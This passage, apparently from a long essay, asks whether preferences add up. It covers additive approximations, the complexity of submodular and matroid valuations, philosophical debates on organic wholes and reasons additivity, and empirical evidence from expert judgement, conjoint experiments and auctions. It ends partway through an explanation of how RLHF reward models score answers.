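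A veto makes every other merit worthless. Suppose a wheelchair user looking for a flat gives one point for each of eight merits if the flat has step-free access, and 0 overall if it doesn't. If 90 per cent of flats have access and each merit is present half the time, all independently, the best additive fit gives 4 points for access and 0.9 for each merit, with a baseline of −3.6. This fit captures 94 per cent of the variance, but it ranks an inaccessible flat with all eight merits, at 3.6, above an accessible one with three merits, at 3.1, even though she can't enter the first.

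All the interactions in this example are of order two, between access and each merit. If she had four more absolute requirements, the highest order would rise to six, but the description would hardly grow, since it would still be the same points and a list of requirements.

With a threshold, nothing changes until enough outcomes hold. For example, a committee might need at least six of its ten members present to vote. If each member is equally likely to attend or not, a sum captures 64 per cent of the variance in whether the committee can vote. It captures 24 per cent if the committee needs eight members and 1 per cent if it needs all ten. A sum does better with a threshold near the middle because one more member is then more likely to change whether the committee can vote.

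The play, the neighbours, the committee and the lamp all have short descriptions because their values depend only on how many outcomes hold. With n outcomes, such a table needs n + 1 numbers, one for each count from 0 to n. For twenty outcomes that is 21 numbers, the same number as the additive model, even though the interactions may reach order twenty. If the outcomes fall into two groups of ten and only the count in each group matters, 11 × 11 = 121 numbers are enough.

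### Most tables have no short description

We can prove by counting that some tables can't be shortened by any method. If every entry is 0 or 1, a table for twenty outcomes has 1,048,576 entries, so there are 2^1,048,576 different tables. A description is a string of bits, and each string can describe at most one table. Fewer than 2^1,048,567 strings are at least ten bits shorter than the table, so fewer than one table in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. This holds for any language fixed in advance, including weighted formulas, computer programs and neural networks.

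Tolerating some errors doesn't change much. If a description may get up to 10 per cent of the entries wrong, it can stand for many tables, but at most about 2^(0.469 × 1,048,576) of them. Most tables therefore still need more than 556,000 bits.

These tables are mostly random patterns of 0s and 1s, which may not match anyone's preferences. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, show that some tables remain hard to compress even if the agent wants every outcome, so that adding one never makes things worse. Suppose a combination of twenty outcomes has value 0 if fewer than ten hold and 1 if more than ten hold. The 184,756 combinations in which exactly ten hold can have 0s and 1s in any pattern. Whatever the pattern, adding an outcome never lowers the value, and some of these tables need at least 184,756 bits.

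Nisan and Segal use a similar construction for diminishing returns, where an outcome adds no more to a combination than to any smaller combination within it. Functions with this property are called submodular. With twenty outcomes, let a combination of up to nine be worth 0.1 per outcome, a combination of exactly ten be worth anything from 0.95 to 1, and any larger combination be worth 1. The tenth outcome adds between 0.05 and 0.1, and the eleventh adds at most 0.05, so the function is submodular. This again leaves 184,756 values to choose freely.

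### Gross substitutes and matroids

Economists often study a narrower class of preferences called gross substitutes. If the outcomes are items for sale, this condition means that when some prices rise, at least one best bundle at the new prices still includes every item the agent had chosen whose price did not change. The theatre company's preferences violate this condition because if the cast becomes too expensive, the company no longer has any use for the hall.

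If all bidders in a market have gross substitutes preferences, the items can be priced so that every bidder can have a bundle they like best. Balcan and Harvey cite proofs that for any valuation outside this class, adding bidders with very simple valuations can make such prices impossible.

Even these preferences can be too complicated to describe briefly. The reason is matroids, which generalize the idea of linearly independent vectors. In a matroid, some sets of items are called independent, and these sets follow two rules. Every subset of an independent set is independent, and if one independent set is larger than another, some item found only in the larger set can be added to the smaller one while keeping it independent. The rank of any set is the size of its largest independent subset. Using rank as the value of each combination always gives preferences that satisfy gross substitutes.

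Some matroids have short descriptions. In a partition matroid, the items fall into groups, and an independent set contains at most one item from each group. This could describe a tourist who can choose from several outings each day but benefits from only one per day. The value of a set of outings is the number of days with at least one outing, and the full description is a list of which outings belong to which day.

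But most matroids are harder to describe. *On the number of matroids* (Bansal, Pendavingh and van der Pol, 2012) explains a construction that goes back to Donald Knuth. For twenty outcomes, it works as follows.

A value function can equal the number of outcomes that hold, up to a maximum of ten, except that some combinations of exactly ten outcomes are lowered from 10 to 9. Returns still diminish as long as no two lowered combinations differ by a single swap. If two did, they would share nine outcomes, with A added in one and B in the other. Adding B to the nine would then gain nothing, but adding B after A would raise the value from 9 to 10.

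We can find combinations that are never a single swap apart by numbering the outcomes from 1 to 20, adding up the numbers in each combination of ten, and taking the remainder after dividing by 20. A single swap changes the total by at least 1 and at most 19, so it always changes the remainder, and two combinations with the same remainder are never one swap apart. There are 20 possible remainders and 184,756 combinations, so at least 9,238 combinations share a remainder. We can lower any selection of these, and each selection gives a different matroid. There are therefore at least 2^9,238 matroids, so some need at least 9,238 bits.

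| Preferences over twenty outcomes | Bits |
|---|---|
| Any table of 0s and 1s | some need at least 1,048,576 |
| The agent wants every outcome | some need at least 184,756 |
| Diminishing returns | some need at least 184,756 |
| Gross substitutes | some need at least 9,238 |
| Additive ranking | at most 634 |

In general, the construction gives a lower bound that grows roughly as 2^n/n^1.5 bits. Bansal and colleagues prove that for large n, the number of bits needed to specify a matroid is at most about twice this bound. Specifying a matroid therefore takes fewer bits than a table of 0s and 1s by a factor of roughly n^1.5, which is small compared with 2^n.

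Economists have also tried to build every gross-substitutes valuation from simpler ones. Ostrovsky and Paes Leme conjectured that two operations, applied repeatedly to weighted versions of matroid rank, produce them all. *The Finite Matroid-Based Valuation Conjecture is False* (2019) refutes a version that limits how many items the starting matroids may have, and *On complete classes of valuated matroids* (2021) reports that a complete construction had still not been found. Even a complete construction would not make the descriptions short, because it would have to start from matroids that take many bits to describe.

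### What approximation recovers

The matroids in Knuth's construction are easy to approximate. A model that counts the outcomes, stopping at ten, is never wrong by more than 1. The submodular tables of Nisan and Segal are even easier, since a model with 21 numbers can come within 0.025 of the table's value for every combination. These examples do not show whether a short description can always come this close.

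*Sketching Valuation Functions* (Badanidiyuru, Dobzinski and colleagues, 2011) defines an α-sketch as a description whose length is bounded by a fixed power of n and that gives every combination a value between 1/α of its true value and its true value. A 2-sketch may understate a value by up to half but never overstates it. In this research, having nothing has a value of 0, and adding an outcome never makes things worse.

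Goemans and others showed that every such submodular function has a sketch with α of about √n, apart from logarithmic factors. The sketch needs only n weights, because it is the square root of a weighted sum. For example, suppose the value is 1 when at least one of 100 outcomes holds and 0 otherwise. The square root of (number of outcomes that hold)/100 is 0 when none holds and between 0.1 and 1 otherwise, so it is within a factor of √100 = 10 of the true value.

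Cohavi and Dobzinski (2014), in *Faster and Simpler Sketches of Valuation Functions*, give a proof that avoids the geometry of the original. For matroid rank it goes like this:

- For combinations with a value k of at most √n, it is enough to record which outcomes have any value alone. The sketch answers 1 if the combination contains one of these and 0 otherwise, which is within a factor of √n.
- For a larger k, store sets of k/2 outcomes that have value k/2 and don't overlap, and continue until no more will fit. Each contains at least √n/2 outcomes, so there are at most 2√n of them.
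- Any combination with value k contains k outcomes that each contribute 1. At least half of these must appear in the stored sets, or another set would have fitted.
- Some stored set therefore shares at least k/(4√n) outcomes with the combination. The sketch answers with the size of the largest overlap.

The sketch repeats this for each possible k and returns the highest answer, which never exceeds the true value and is within a fixed multiple of √n of it.

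A factor of √n is a poor guarantee. With 100 outcomes, a combination worth 10 could receive a value of 1. But no method can do much better for all gross-substitutes valuations. Balcan and Harvey construct a family of k sets, each containing n^(1/3) outcomes. We can choose separately whether each set has rank n^(1/3) or only 8 log k, and for every pattern of choices there is a matroid with those ranks. The number of sets can grow faster than any fixed power of n, so no short description can record all the choices. A description that gets one wrong is off by the ratio between the two ranks. Balcan and Harvey conclude that gross substitutes have no sketches with α much below n^(1/3)/log n.

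The theorem concerns very large n. Balcan and Harvey illustrate it with a family of n^(log n) sets, for which the "low" rank is below the "high" one only when n exceeds 100 billion. For twenty outcomes, the theorem rules out nothing, but the bound of 9,238 bits for exact descriptions already applies.

Some narrower classes allow much better sketches. In a coverage function, each outcome covers a set of points, such as the households within reach of a radio mast, and the value is the total weight of the points covered. Badanidiyuru and colleagues show that sampling the points and adjusting their weights gives a short sketch of any desired accuracy. Vojnović and Wang (2022), in *Sketching Stochastic Valuation Functions*, consider teams whose members perform unpredictably, where the value may be the expected performance of the best member. They show that describing each member's performance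 with on the order of k log k possible levels is enough to estimate the value of any team of up to k people within a constant factor.

A valuation may have a short description that is impossible to find by asking questions. In an assignment valuation, each item can fill one of several positions, and a bundle's value is the value of the best assignment of its items to positions. Badanidiyuru and colleagues note that these valuations have exact descriptions of polynomial length. But an interviewer who can ask only for the values of bundles needs exponentially many questions to guarantee an approximation factor substantially better than √n. Cohavi and Dobzinski achieve a factor of roughly √n for any submodular valuation with about n^1.5 questions, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

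### Small errors on average

Much better approximations are possible if only the average error matters. In *Optimal Bounds on Approximation of Submodular and XOS Functions by Juntas*, Feldman and Vondrák (2013) consider submodular functions with values between 0 and 1, where all combinations are equally likely. They prove that each can be approximated to within a typical error of ε by a function that uses only on the order of (1/ε²) log(1/ε) outcomes, however large n is. Even additive functions can require on the order of 1/ε² outcomes, so diminishing returns increase the number needed by at most a factor on the order of log(1/ε).

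Suppose an additive model has 10,000 outcomes, each of which adds 0.0001 to the total if it holds. If each holds independently with probability 1/2, the total is usually within 0.01 of 0.5, so a single constant predicts it well without looking at any individual outcome. The proof for submodular functions first selects the outcomes that often make a large difference. Each remaining outcome makes only a small difference, and these variations mostly cancel, so constants can replace their contributions.

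Similarly, earlier work had found that interactions of order up to about 1/ε² are enough for submodular functions, whatever n is. *Tight Bounds on Low-degree Spectral Concentration of Submodular and XOS functions* (2015) shows that an order of at least about 1/ε^0.8 is needed even for a simple function whose value rises with each outcome until half of them hold and then stays the same.

These results ignore errors on rare combinations, so they are compatible with Balcan and Harvey's lower bound. When each outcome holds with probability 1/2, about n/2 outcomes usually hold, whereas the sets in Balcan and Harvey's construction have only n^(1/3). Balcan and Harvey also prove that, in any matroid, almost all sets of the same size have nearly the same rank. A model that only counts how many outcomes hold therefore works for typical combinations, even in matroids with no short description, but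 it may fail for an agent who deliberately looks for unusual combinations.

Diminishing returns are important for keeping the number of outcomes small. Feldman and Vondrák also study XOS functions, which give each combination the highest of several weighted sums. This class includes all submodular functions that never decrease and start at 0. Some XOS functions need at least 2^(c/ε) outcomes for the same average accuracy, where c is a positive constant. Badanidiyuru and colleagues use the stricter standard of a sketch and show that some XOS functions can't be approximated within a factor substantially better than √n.

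### Dividing items between two people

Nisan and Segal ask whether people who only need to make a joint decision could avoid describing their full valuations. Suppose Ann and Bob want to divide L items between them to maximize the total value of their bundles. Each knows only their own valuation, and both answer honestly. This problem arises in combinatorial auctions, where bidders can bid on bundles such as groups of radio licences.

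In the worst case, finding the best division takes at least as much communication as fully describing one person's valuation, which takes 2^L − 1 numbers. To see why, suppose Ann has an arbitrary valuation v, and Bob values each bundle at v(all items) minus v(the items left for Ann). Every division then has the same total value, v(all items).

Suppose that two different valuations Ann might have, v and w, lead to exactly the same conversation when each is paired with Bob's matching valuation. Each person's messages depend only on their own valuation and what they have heard, so the conversation would also be the same if Ann had v and Bob had the match for w, or if Ann had w and Bob had the match for v. In all four cases Ann receives the same bundle S.

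For S to be the best choice in the first mixed case, v − w must be at least as high for S as for any other bundle. In the second mixed case, the same must hold for w − v. The difference v − w is therefore the same for every bundle. Both valuations give 0 to the empty bundle, so the difference is 0 and v equals w, which contradicts the assumption that v and w differ. Each valuation that Ann might have therefore requires a different conversation.

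The problem remains even if Ann and Bob accept an approximate answer. They can always get at least half of the maximum value by giving everything to whoever values the whole collection more. But to guarantee more than half, they must exchange at least as many bits as there are bundles of exactly L/2 items. Nisan and Segal calculate that for 40 items this is about 16 gigabytes, or 164 years of continuous typing. Their proof uses valuations with only 0s and 1s, for which any division that isn't optimal loses at least half of the maximum value.

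If Ann and Bob both have diminishing returns, finding the exact optimum still takes exponentially many numbers. With gross substitutes, one price per item is enough to confirm that a division is the best possible. Nisan and Segal also give a procedure that finds such a division, to any desired accuracy, with communication that grows only polynomially in L. At each step, Ann and Bob see proposed prices, and either can name a bundle that would leave them better off than a stated target, if there is one. For 40 items, some gross-substitutes valuations take more than 3.4 billion bits to describe, but Ann and Bob can confirm the best division with 40 prices.

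## Do people's values add up?

Whether people's values add up depends partly on what we count as an outcome. Philosophers have argued for over a century about whether the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, and much of the dispute is about which parts to list. Psychologists and economists usually fix the list in advance and measure how far people's judgements and choices differ from what a sum of the parts' values would predict.

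### Organic wholes and contrasting cases

The philosopher G. E. Moore rejected addition as a general rule in 1903. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he gives the example of a person who is aware of a beautiful object. Moore thinks the object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it, and that awareness has little value by itself, since being aware of something dull may be worth nothing. But he thinks awareness of something beautiful has great value. He gives no numbers, but if the object and the awareness were worth 1 each and the two together 20, the interaction would be worth 18.

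Moore calls a whole "organic" if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. He also insists that a part keeps the value it has alone, so the difference belongs to the whole. The Möbius expansion likewise puts the difference in a separate term for the pair. Moore's principle is therefore consistent with the expansion, and implies only that the parts' individual weights are not always enough. Because the difference can be any size, the principle could be true even if the sum were nearly always close to the value of the whole.

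Moral philosophers sometimes rely on addition without saying so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a well-known argument by James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels sees no moral difference between what the two men do, and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

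Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objects to this kind of inference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the inference assumes that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each factor. In another pair of cases, also alike except that one is a killing, the killing might seem far worse. The same reasoning would then show that killing is worse in itself, which contradicts the first conclusion, so the reasoning can't be valid for both pairs. Kagan also asks why the factors should combine by addition instead of multiplication or some other function.

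Suppose an act's wrongness is the product of two numbers rather than their sum. The first number is 2 for killing and 1 for letting die. The second is 3 if the agent has no justification and 0 if the agent has a complete one.

| | No justification | Complete justification |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | 6 | 0 |
| Letting die | 3 | 0 |

Someone who compared killing with letting die only in justified cases would conclude that killing is no worse, although it is twice as bad in unjustified cases. With ten yes-or-no factors, the other nine can be set in 512 ways while one varies. An additive model requires that one factor to make the same difference in all 512 settings, and Rachels's pair tests only one of them.

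### Either reason, or both

Keeling (2021), in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, applies addition to reasons for acting. Each factor counts as 1 if it holds and −1 if it does not. We multiply each value by the factor's weight, add the results, and conclude that the agent ought to act if the total is above zero or, in another version, at least zero.

In one of Keeling's examples, you need baked beans and a purple scarf, and you ought to go into a shop if it sells either. In another, you want a plant that flowers in the summer and needs little water, and you ought to buy the one your friend suggests only if it meets both conditions. Keeling argues that the additive model can handle either example, but not both.

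Suppose the weights are w1 and w2. If only the first factor holds, the total is w1 − w2. If only the second holds, it is w2 − w1. Each total is the negative of the other, so they can't both be positive or both be negative. In the shop example you ought to act in both situations, which is possible only if both totals are zero and a total of zero is enough to justify acting. In the plant example you ought to act in neither, which is possible only if both totals are zero and zero isn't enough.

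Keeling considers weights that are ranges instead of exact numbers. If each weight lies between 0.5 and 1, the total with one factor present lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A rule to act if any weights in the ranges favour it fits the shop but not the plant, and the reverse is true of a rule that requires all of them to favour it.

Counting an absent factor as 0 instead of −1 doesn't help either if the model has no baseline. The shop example then works if the total must be above zero. But the plant example still fails because neither factor is enough alone, so neither weight can be positive, and therefore their sum can't be positive.

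A baseline removes the formal problem. With both weights equal to 1, the totals are as follows.

| Factors that hold | No baseline | Baseline of 1 | Baseline of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| One | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Neither | −2 | −1 | −3 |

With a baseline of 1, either factor alone is enough, and with a baseline of −1, both are necessary. Keeling grants this, but objects that the baseline acts as an extra reason that people don't seem to consider when they deliberate. He also points out that the two examples need different baselines, and that additivists must explain what determines each baseline without appealing to the verdicts the model is supposed to explain.

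He supports this with two cases about a witness who may have seen two defendants enter a bank. In one case, the court asks her to confirm that she saw both. In the other, it asks her to confirm that she saw at least one. The same two facts are relevant in each case, so we can't choose the baseline by ranking those facts by importance.

For the shop and the plant, though, an ordinary drawback can explain the difference. Going into a shop takes a minute, so one item is worth the trouble, while a plant costs money and takes up space. Keeling assumes that such background considerations balance exactly, and there is usually no reason to expect that. His dilemma is a serious problem for a theory in which the listed reasons alone must determine what to do. The additive model defined here already includes the baseline as one of its numbers, so the dilemma doesn't require any more numbers.

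The additive model can't represent two other examples, even with a baseline. Keeling describes a bomb controlled by two switches, both up, which explodes if exactly one is flipped. Two villains are each trying to reach a different switch, and we ought to panic if exactly one of them gets past the guards. In the additive model, the totals for "both" and "neither" always average to the baseline, and so do the totals for the two situations in which only one villain succeeds. But the first two totals must be too low for panic and the other two high enough, so the two pairs can't have the same average. The philosopher John Horty's example of a runner has the same structure. Heat and rain are each a reason to stay at home, but rain makes the heat easier to bear, so the runner might go out if it is both hot and raining or neither, but stay at home if it is only one.

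Keeling doesn't think these two examples refute the additive model. An additivist can say that we should panic because the bomb will explode, and that the villains' success matters only for that reason. Once "the bomb will explode" is on the list of outcomes, a single weight is enough.

### Adding what the list left out

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a general version of this reply. If an agent has a basic desire for something, more of it should always be better when everything else that matters to the agent stays the same. So if preferences over a list of outcomes aren't separable, the list doesn't capture all of the agent's basic desires.

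The textbook's example is someone who likes a glass of wine now and then but doesn't want one every day. Whether they want wine on Thursday depends on whether they had it on Wednesday, so a list that records only which days have wine can't give the right ranking. The textbook suggests also recording, for each day, whether they had wine the day before.

Suppose a glass of wine is worth 2 after a day without wine and −1 after a day with wine, and a day without wine is worth 0. A week with wine only on days 2, 4 and 5 is then worth 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. The sum now works only because each day's value is assigned to a combination of two facts, whether there was wine that day and whether there was wine the day before. Separate weights for "wine today" and "wine yesterday" wouldn't work, because the value of wine today depends on whether there was wine yesterday. A sum of weights needs another outcome,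 "wine for the second day running", with a weight of −3. The three glasses then contribute 6 and the second day running subtracts 3, which again gives 3.

This repair doesn't reduce the number of weights. If each day can have its own values, twenty days need 40 numbers, as they did for the agent who found two evenings out in a row tiring. The only change is that we now call the interactions outcomes. (If the values are the same on every day, 2 and −3 are enough, but that saving comes from the repetition.)

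The new outcomes also logically depend on the old ones. Wine for the second day running is impossible without wine today, and adding a glass on Wednesday can make Thursday the second day running. We therefore can't test strong separability in the usual way, by changing one outcome and keeping the others fixed.

Adding enough new outcomes can make any table additive, as with Shoham's factors. If every conjunction of outcomes can itself count as an outcome, the weights are the coefficients of the Möbius expansion. There can be up to 2^n − 1 of these besides the baseline, so the additive model may need as many numbers as the full table. If we always allow such additions, no preferences over yes-or-no outcomes could count as evidence against additivity.

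Brown (2020) reaches a similar result with a different argument in *The Significance of Value Additivity*. He considers an agent for whom happiness is good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one. For each of the four combinations of virtue or vice with happiness or unhappiness, he defines a part, which is the fact that this combination does not hold. Each combination then contains three parts, which rule out the other three combinations. Brown shows that we can always choose values for the parts so that they add up to the value of each combination.

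| Combination | Value | Value of the part that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 6 | −2 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 | 0 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 2 | 2 |
| Vicious and happy | 0 | 4 |

For example, "virtuous and happy" contains the parts worth 0, 2 and 4, which add up to 6. The same method works for any table, but it always needs as many parts as there are combinations. Brown concludes that additivity places no real constraint on the values of complete combinations. He argues that it matters more for things whose parts can exist alone. A painter can cut a picture into quarters and display one of them, so the value of that quarter matters too. A picture can be good because its halves contrast, even if neither half is good on its own.

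Brown considers the objection that he derives the parts' values from the whole, when the parts should explain why the whole has its value. He replies that he is discussing only whether the parts' values can add up to the value of the whole. Additivity also matters because it can reduce the number of values needed. A sum is informative if it uses few parts, whether or not those parts could exist alone.

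Some redescriptions do save numbers. Brown reports that the philosopher Graham Oddie requires factors to be freely combinable, so that any choice from one is compatible with any choice from the others. "Wine today" and "wine for the second day running" fail this test. But in the example of virtue and happiness, we can replace "happy" with "as happy or unhappy as she deserves", which is true of a happy virtuous person and of an unhappy vicious one. This factor combines freely with being virtuous or vicious. A baseline of 0, a weight of 4 for virtue and a weight of 2 for getting what one deserves give exactly 6, 4, 2 and 0, so three numbers replace four.

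The saving can be much larger. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* mentions an agent who wants pleasure to stay constant from day to day, and treats this as a further basic desire. Suppose each of twenty days is either pleasant or not, and the agent gets a bonus if all twenty are alike. Treating "all twenty days are alike" as a basic desire takes one weight, while the Möbius expansion of the same bonus has 1,048,576 non-zero coefficients.

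The reply that some desires are missing from the list is most convincing when adding a few outcomes explains many choices. If every new choice requires another outcome, the additive model grows toward the size of the full table. Whether a few additions are enough to explain people's choices is an empirical question, and the answer will depend on which outcomes the researcher listed to begin with.

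### How experts combine yes-or-no signs

Much of the evidence on how people combine information comes from research on expert judgement. *Man vs Model of Man* gives the examples of a pathologist who judges from laboratory findings how likely a patient is to have a disease, and a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who judges from telephone interviews whether callers will try to kill themselves. These are judgements about facts rather than about what the experts want, so how experts combine information is only indirect evidence about people's values.

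Psychologists call a judgement "configural" if the effect of one piece of information depends on another. In *An Analysis-of-Variance Model for the Assessment of Configural Cue Utilization in Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer (1968) measured this with nine radiologists, who rated how likely it was that stomach ulcers were malignant, based on X-ray signs that were each present or absent. Because the researchers combined the signs systematically, they could separate the effect of each sign from the interactions among them.

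The effect of one sign on a radiologist's rating often depended on other signs, but these interactions explained little of the variation in the ratings. Even for the radiologist who relied on interactions most, the largest one accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variance. The most important single sign usually accounted for 10 to 40 times as much variance as the largest interaction. On average, a sum of the signs' separate effects accounted for about 90 per cent of the reliable variance, the part that would recur if the same radiologist rated the same cases again.

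These percentages make the interactions seem smaller than they were, because variance depends on squared differences. Suppose each sign is present in half the cases, and one sign accounts for ten times as much variance as its interaction with a second sign. If the first sign raises the rating by 1 point on average, it adds 1.32 points when the second is present and 0.68 when it is absent, a nearly twofold difference. Even if the first sign accounts for 40 times as much variance as the interaction, the two effects are 1.16 and 0.84 points.

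Paul Slovic used the same technique to study two stockbrokers, who rated the growth potential of stocks from 11 factors in financial reports. He found substantial configural judgement in both brokers, meaning that the effect of one factor on a rating depended on the other factors. Two people are too few to show what is typical of stockbrokers, but the result shows that the technique can detect substantial interactions, so the small interactions among the radiologists' signs were not simply a limit of the method.

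### Why simple sums predict so well

Linear models also became popular because they often predict better than experts. In the mid-1950s, Paul Meehl collected clinicians' judgements that became a standard test. According to Ganzach (2000), researchers mainly used these data to examine whether the clinicians' judgements correlated better with the truth than a linear model's predictions did.

Robyn Dawes collected several such comparisons in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In Meehl's data, clinicians used personality test scores to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Their judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for linear models fitted to each clinician's own judgements. In another study, students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades. Their predictions had an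 average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, compared with 0.50 for linear models of their judgements and 0.60 for a model that gave every variable equal weight.

A model of a judge can outperform the judge because it applies the same weights every time, while people are inconsistent. This is a good reason to use a sum for prediction, but it doesn't show that the judge's considerations combine additively or that the true outcome is additive, since the sum is being compared with a person who makes errors. A correlation of 0.60 leaves most of the variance unexplained, and some of it could come from interactions.

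Another of Dawes's examples shows how well a sum can fit a rule that isn't additive. In an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, objects had three features, each scored from 1 to 6. An object with scores i, j and k was worth ij + ik + jk, so an extra point on one feature added the sum of the other two scores. If all 216 combinations are equally common, the best additive model adds 7 to an object's worth for each extra point on any feature. It accounts for 94 per cent of the variance in worth, a correlation of 0.97.

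| Scores | Worth | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6 | 108 | 89.25 |
| 4, 4, 5 | 56 | 54.25 |
| 6, 6, 1 | 48 | 54.25 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 48 | 47.25 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | −15.75 |

The sum does well here because a higher score on any feature always helps, and because most objects have middling scores, for which the products are close to a sum. The errors are larger at the extremes. The model undervalues the best object by almost 19 points. It also can't distinguish a balanced object with scores of 4, 4 and 5 from one with scores of 6, 6 and 1, because both add up to 13.

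With yes-or-no features, the same rule gives one point for each pair of features that are both present. If each feature is present half the time, the best additive model accounts for 80 per cent of the variance, although no feature is worth anything alone. An additive model can account for even more of the variance and still miss a veto. For the wheelchair user's flats, a sum captured 94 per cent but ranked a flat she couldn't enter above one she could. A high share therefore means that a sum works on average in the sample, but its errors can still affect the cases in which an agent has to choose.

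A sum can make the best available guess in every case and still lose important information about how reliable each guess is. *The utilization of configural indicators in decision making* describes two clues. The first is right 70 per cent of the time on average, while the second has no predictive value alone. But the first is right 90 per cent of the time when the second has one value, and only 50 per cent of the time when it has the other.

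Suppose both values of each clue are equally common. An additive model ignores the second clue and follows the first. It is right 70 per cent of the time, and no other rule based on the two clues does better. But it gives a probability of 70 per cent whether the true figure is 90 or 50, and it captures only half of the variance in the probabilities. A doctor who could order another test would want to know whether the true figure was 90 or 50.

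### Choices between described options

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options with randomly assigned features, such as two imaginary candidates for office. Researchers usually report how much each feature changes an option's chance of being chosen, averaged over all the other features. They can calculate these averages even when a feature's effect depends on the other features, so although the averages resemble the weights of an additive model, they aren't evidence for additivity. To check for additivity, researchers must test separately for interactions between features.

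*Ethnic Voting and Accountability in Africa* (Carlson, 2015) reports a choice experiment in Uganda that varied candidates' ethnicity and record in office. A good record increased support for candidates from the voter's own ethnic group but had little effect on support for other candidates. An additive model that gives a good record one weight would therefore underestimate its effect for candidates from the voter's group and overestimate it for the others.

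The size of an interaction can also depend on which feature values a researcher treats as the baseline, as it did when we redescribed outcomes in the Möbius expansion. Egami and Imai (2019), in *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments*, propose a measure that doesn't depend on the baseline. It averages over all the values of each feature instead of comparing everything with one reference combination. They apply it to an experiment on ethnic voting.

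Experiments often miss interactions because they collect too few answers to detect them. With two yes-or-no features, a feature's average effect is the difference between two halves of the data. The interaction is a difference between two differences, each based on half the data, so its standard error is twice as large. An experiment therefore needs four times as many answers to measure an interaction as precisely as an average effect. If the interaction is half as large as the average effect, it takes sixteen times as many answers to detect it as reliably. With twenty features there are also 190 pairs to test, so some will seem to interact by chance even if none do.

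### Linked votes and bundles of licences

Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, prove that when voters' preferences about different proposals are linked, voting on each proposal separately can produce a combination that every voter considers the worst. Suppose three voters in a town are deciding on three expensive projects. Each wants a different pair and ranks paying for all three last. If they vote for the pairs they want, each project gets two votes out of three, and all three pass.

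This can't happen if the voters' preferences are separable. A voter who always wanted the first two projects and never wanted the third would still prefer all three to the third alone, so having all three wouldn't be the worst result.

We can't learn from ballots alone how often preferences are linked. A ballot on twenty proposals records only twenty yes-or-no answers, not what the voter thinks of the other 1,048,575 combinations. People who support one proposal may tend to support another simply because they have similar tastes, even if neither proposal is worth more to them when the other passes.

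In *A Theory of Nonseparable Preferences in Survey Responses* (2001), Dean Lacy reports an opinion survey that varied the order of its questions. If a person's view on one issue depends on what happens with another, an earlier question may change the situation they have in mind when they answer a later one. Lacy found such order effects on issues that respondents treated as linked, but not on issues about which they had separable preferences. Inconsistent answers may therefore come from interactions that the questions leave out, as well as from carelessness or ignorance. The experiment doesn't measure how much value these interactions account for.

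Auctions provide evidence from choices with large amounts of money at stake. A mobile phone company may value a licence for one region more if it also holds licences for neighbouring regions, because it can then offer customers continuous coverage. *Synergies in Wireless Telephony* (Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues, 1997) looked for this effect in American licence auctions. The price a winner pays depends on how high the runner-up was willing to bid, so if the effect exists, a licence should sell for more when the runner-up holds licences next to it. The paper found modest evidence that it does.

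Fox and Bajari (2013), in *Measuring the Efficiency of an FCC Spectrum Auction*, studied a 1995–96 auction of 493 licences. They used which companies won which licences to estimate what bidders valued, assuming that no two winners could have increased their total value by swapping a pair of licences. The estimates indicated that geographically close licences were complements. They calculated that selling four large regional licences instead would have raised the allocation's total value by 48 per cent.

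That figure depends on the assumption about swaps. The bidders were also companies seeking profit, so the interactions reflect the costs and revenues of running a network. These interactions depend on how close the regions are and how many people live there, so Fox and Bajari could summarize complementarity across the 121,278 possible pairs of the 493 licences with a few measures based on distance and population, instead of a separate number for each pair.

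## Do learned reward models gain the same compression?

Studies of people's choices usually begin with a short list of features, but developers of AI chatbots have no such list. A chatbot's answer can be almost any text, and people who compare two answers may care about accuracy, length, tone or something nobody thought to record. Developers therefore train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, on people's choices between answers. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

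A reward model can score any text with a fixed number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so it compresses preferences that no table could hold. How much it compresses depends on whether we count its parameters or the features needed to predict its scores. A network may have billions of parameters, while a few dozen features that people can name predict most of its scores. The number of human judgements needed to train it is a separate quantity, and can be far smaller than the number of parameters.

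### How a reward model learns and scores

Each training example contains a prompt, two answers to it, and a record of which answer a person chose. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use the Bradley–Terry model of noisy choice again. The probability that the person prefers the first answer is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is now the first answer's score minus the second's.

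Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the network scores two answers at 1.2 and 0.2, it predicts a 73 per cent chance that a person will choose the higher-scoring one. If the person does, training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the person chooses the other answer, training pushes to narrow the gap almost three times as hard, because the push is proportional to the probability that the network gave to the answer the person rejected.

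The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 100 to the scores of all answers to one prompt would change no prediction. Comparisons can't determine the additive model's single baseline either, but here each prompt has its own baseline. We therefore can't learn from choices between answers to the same prompt whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a good answer to another.

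To score an answer, the network converts the prompt and the answer into a list of numbers, called features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get the score r:

r = w1·f1 + w2·f2 + … + wd·fd.

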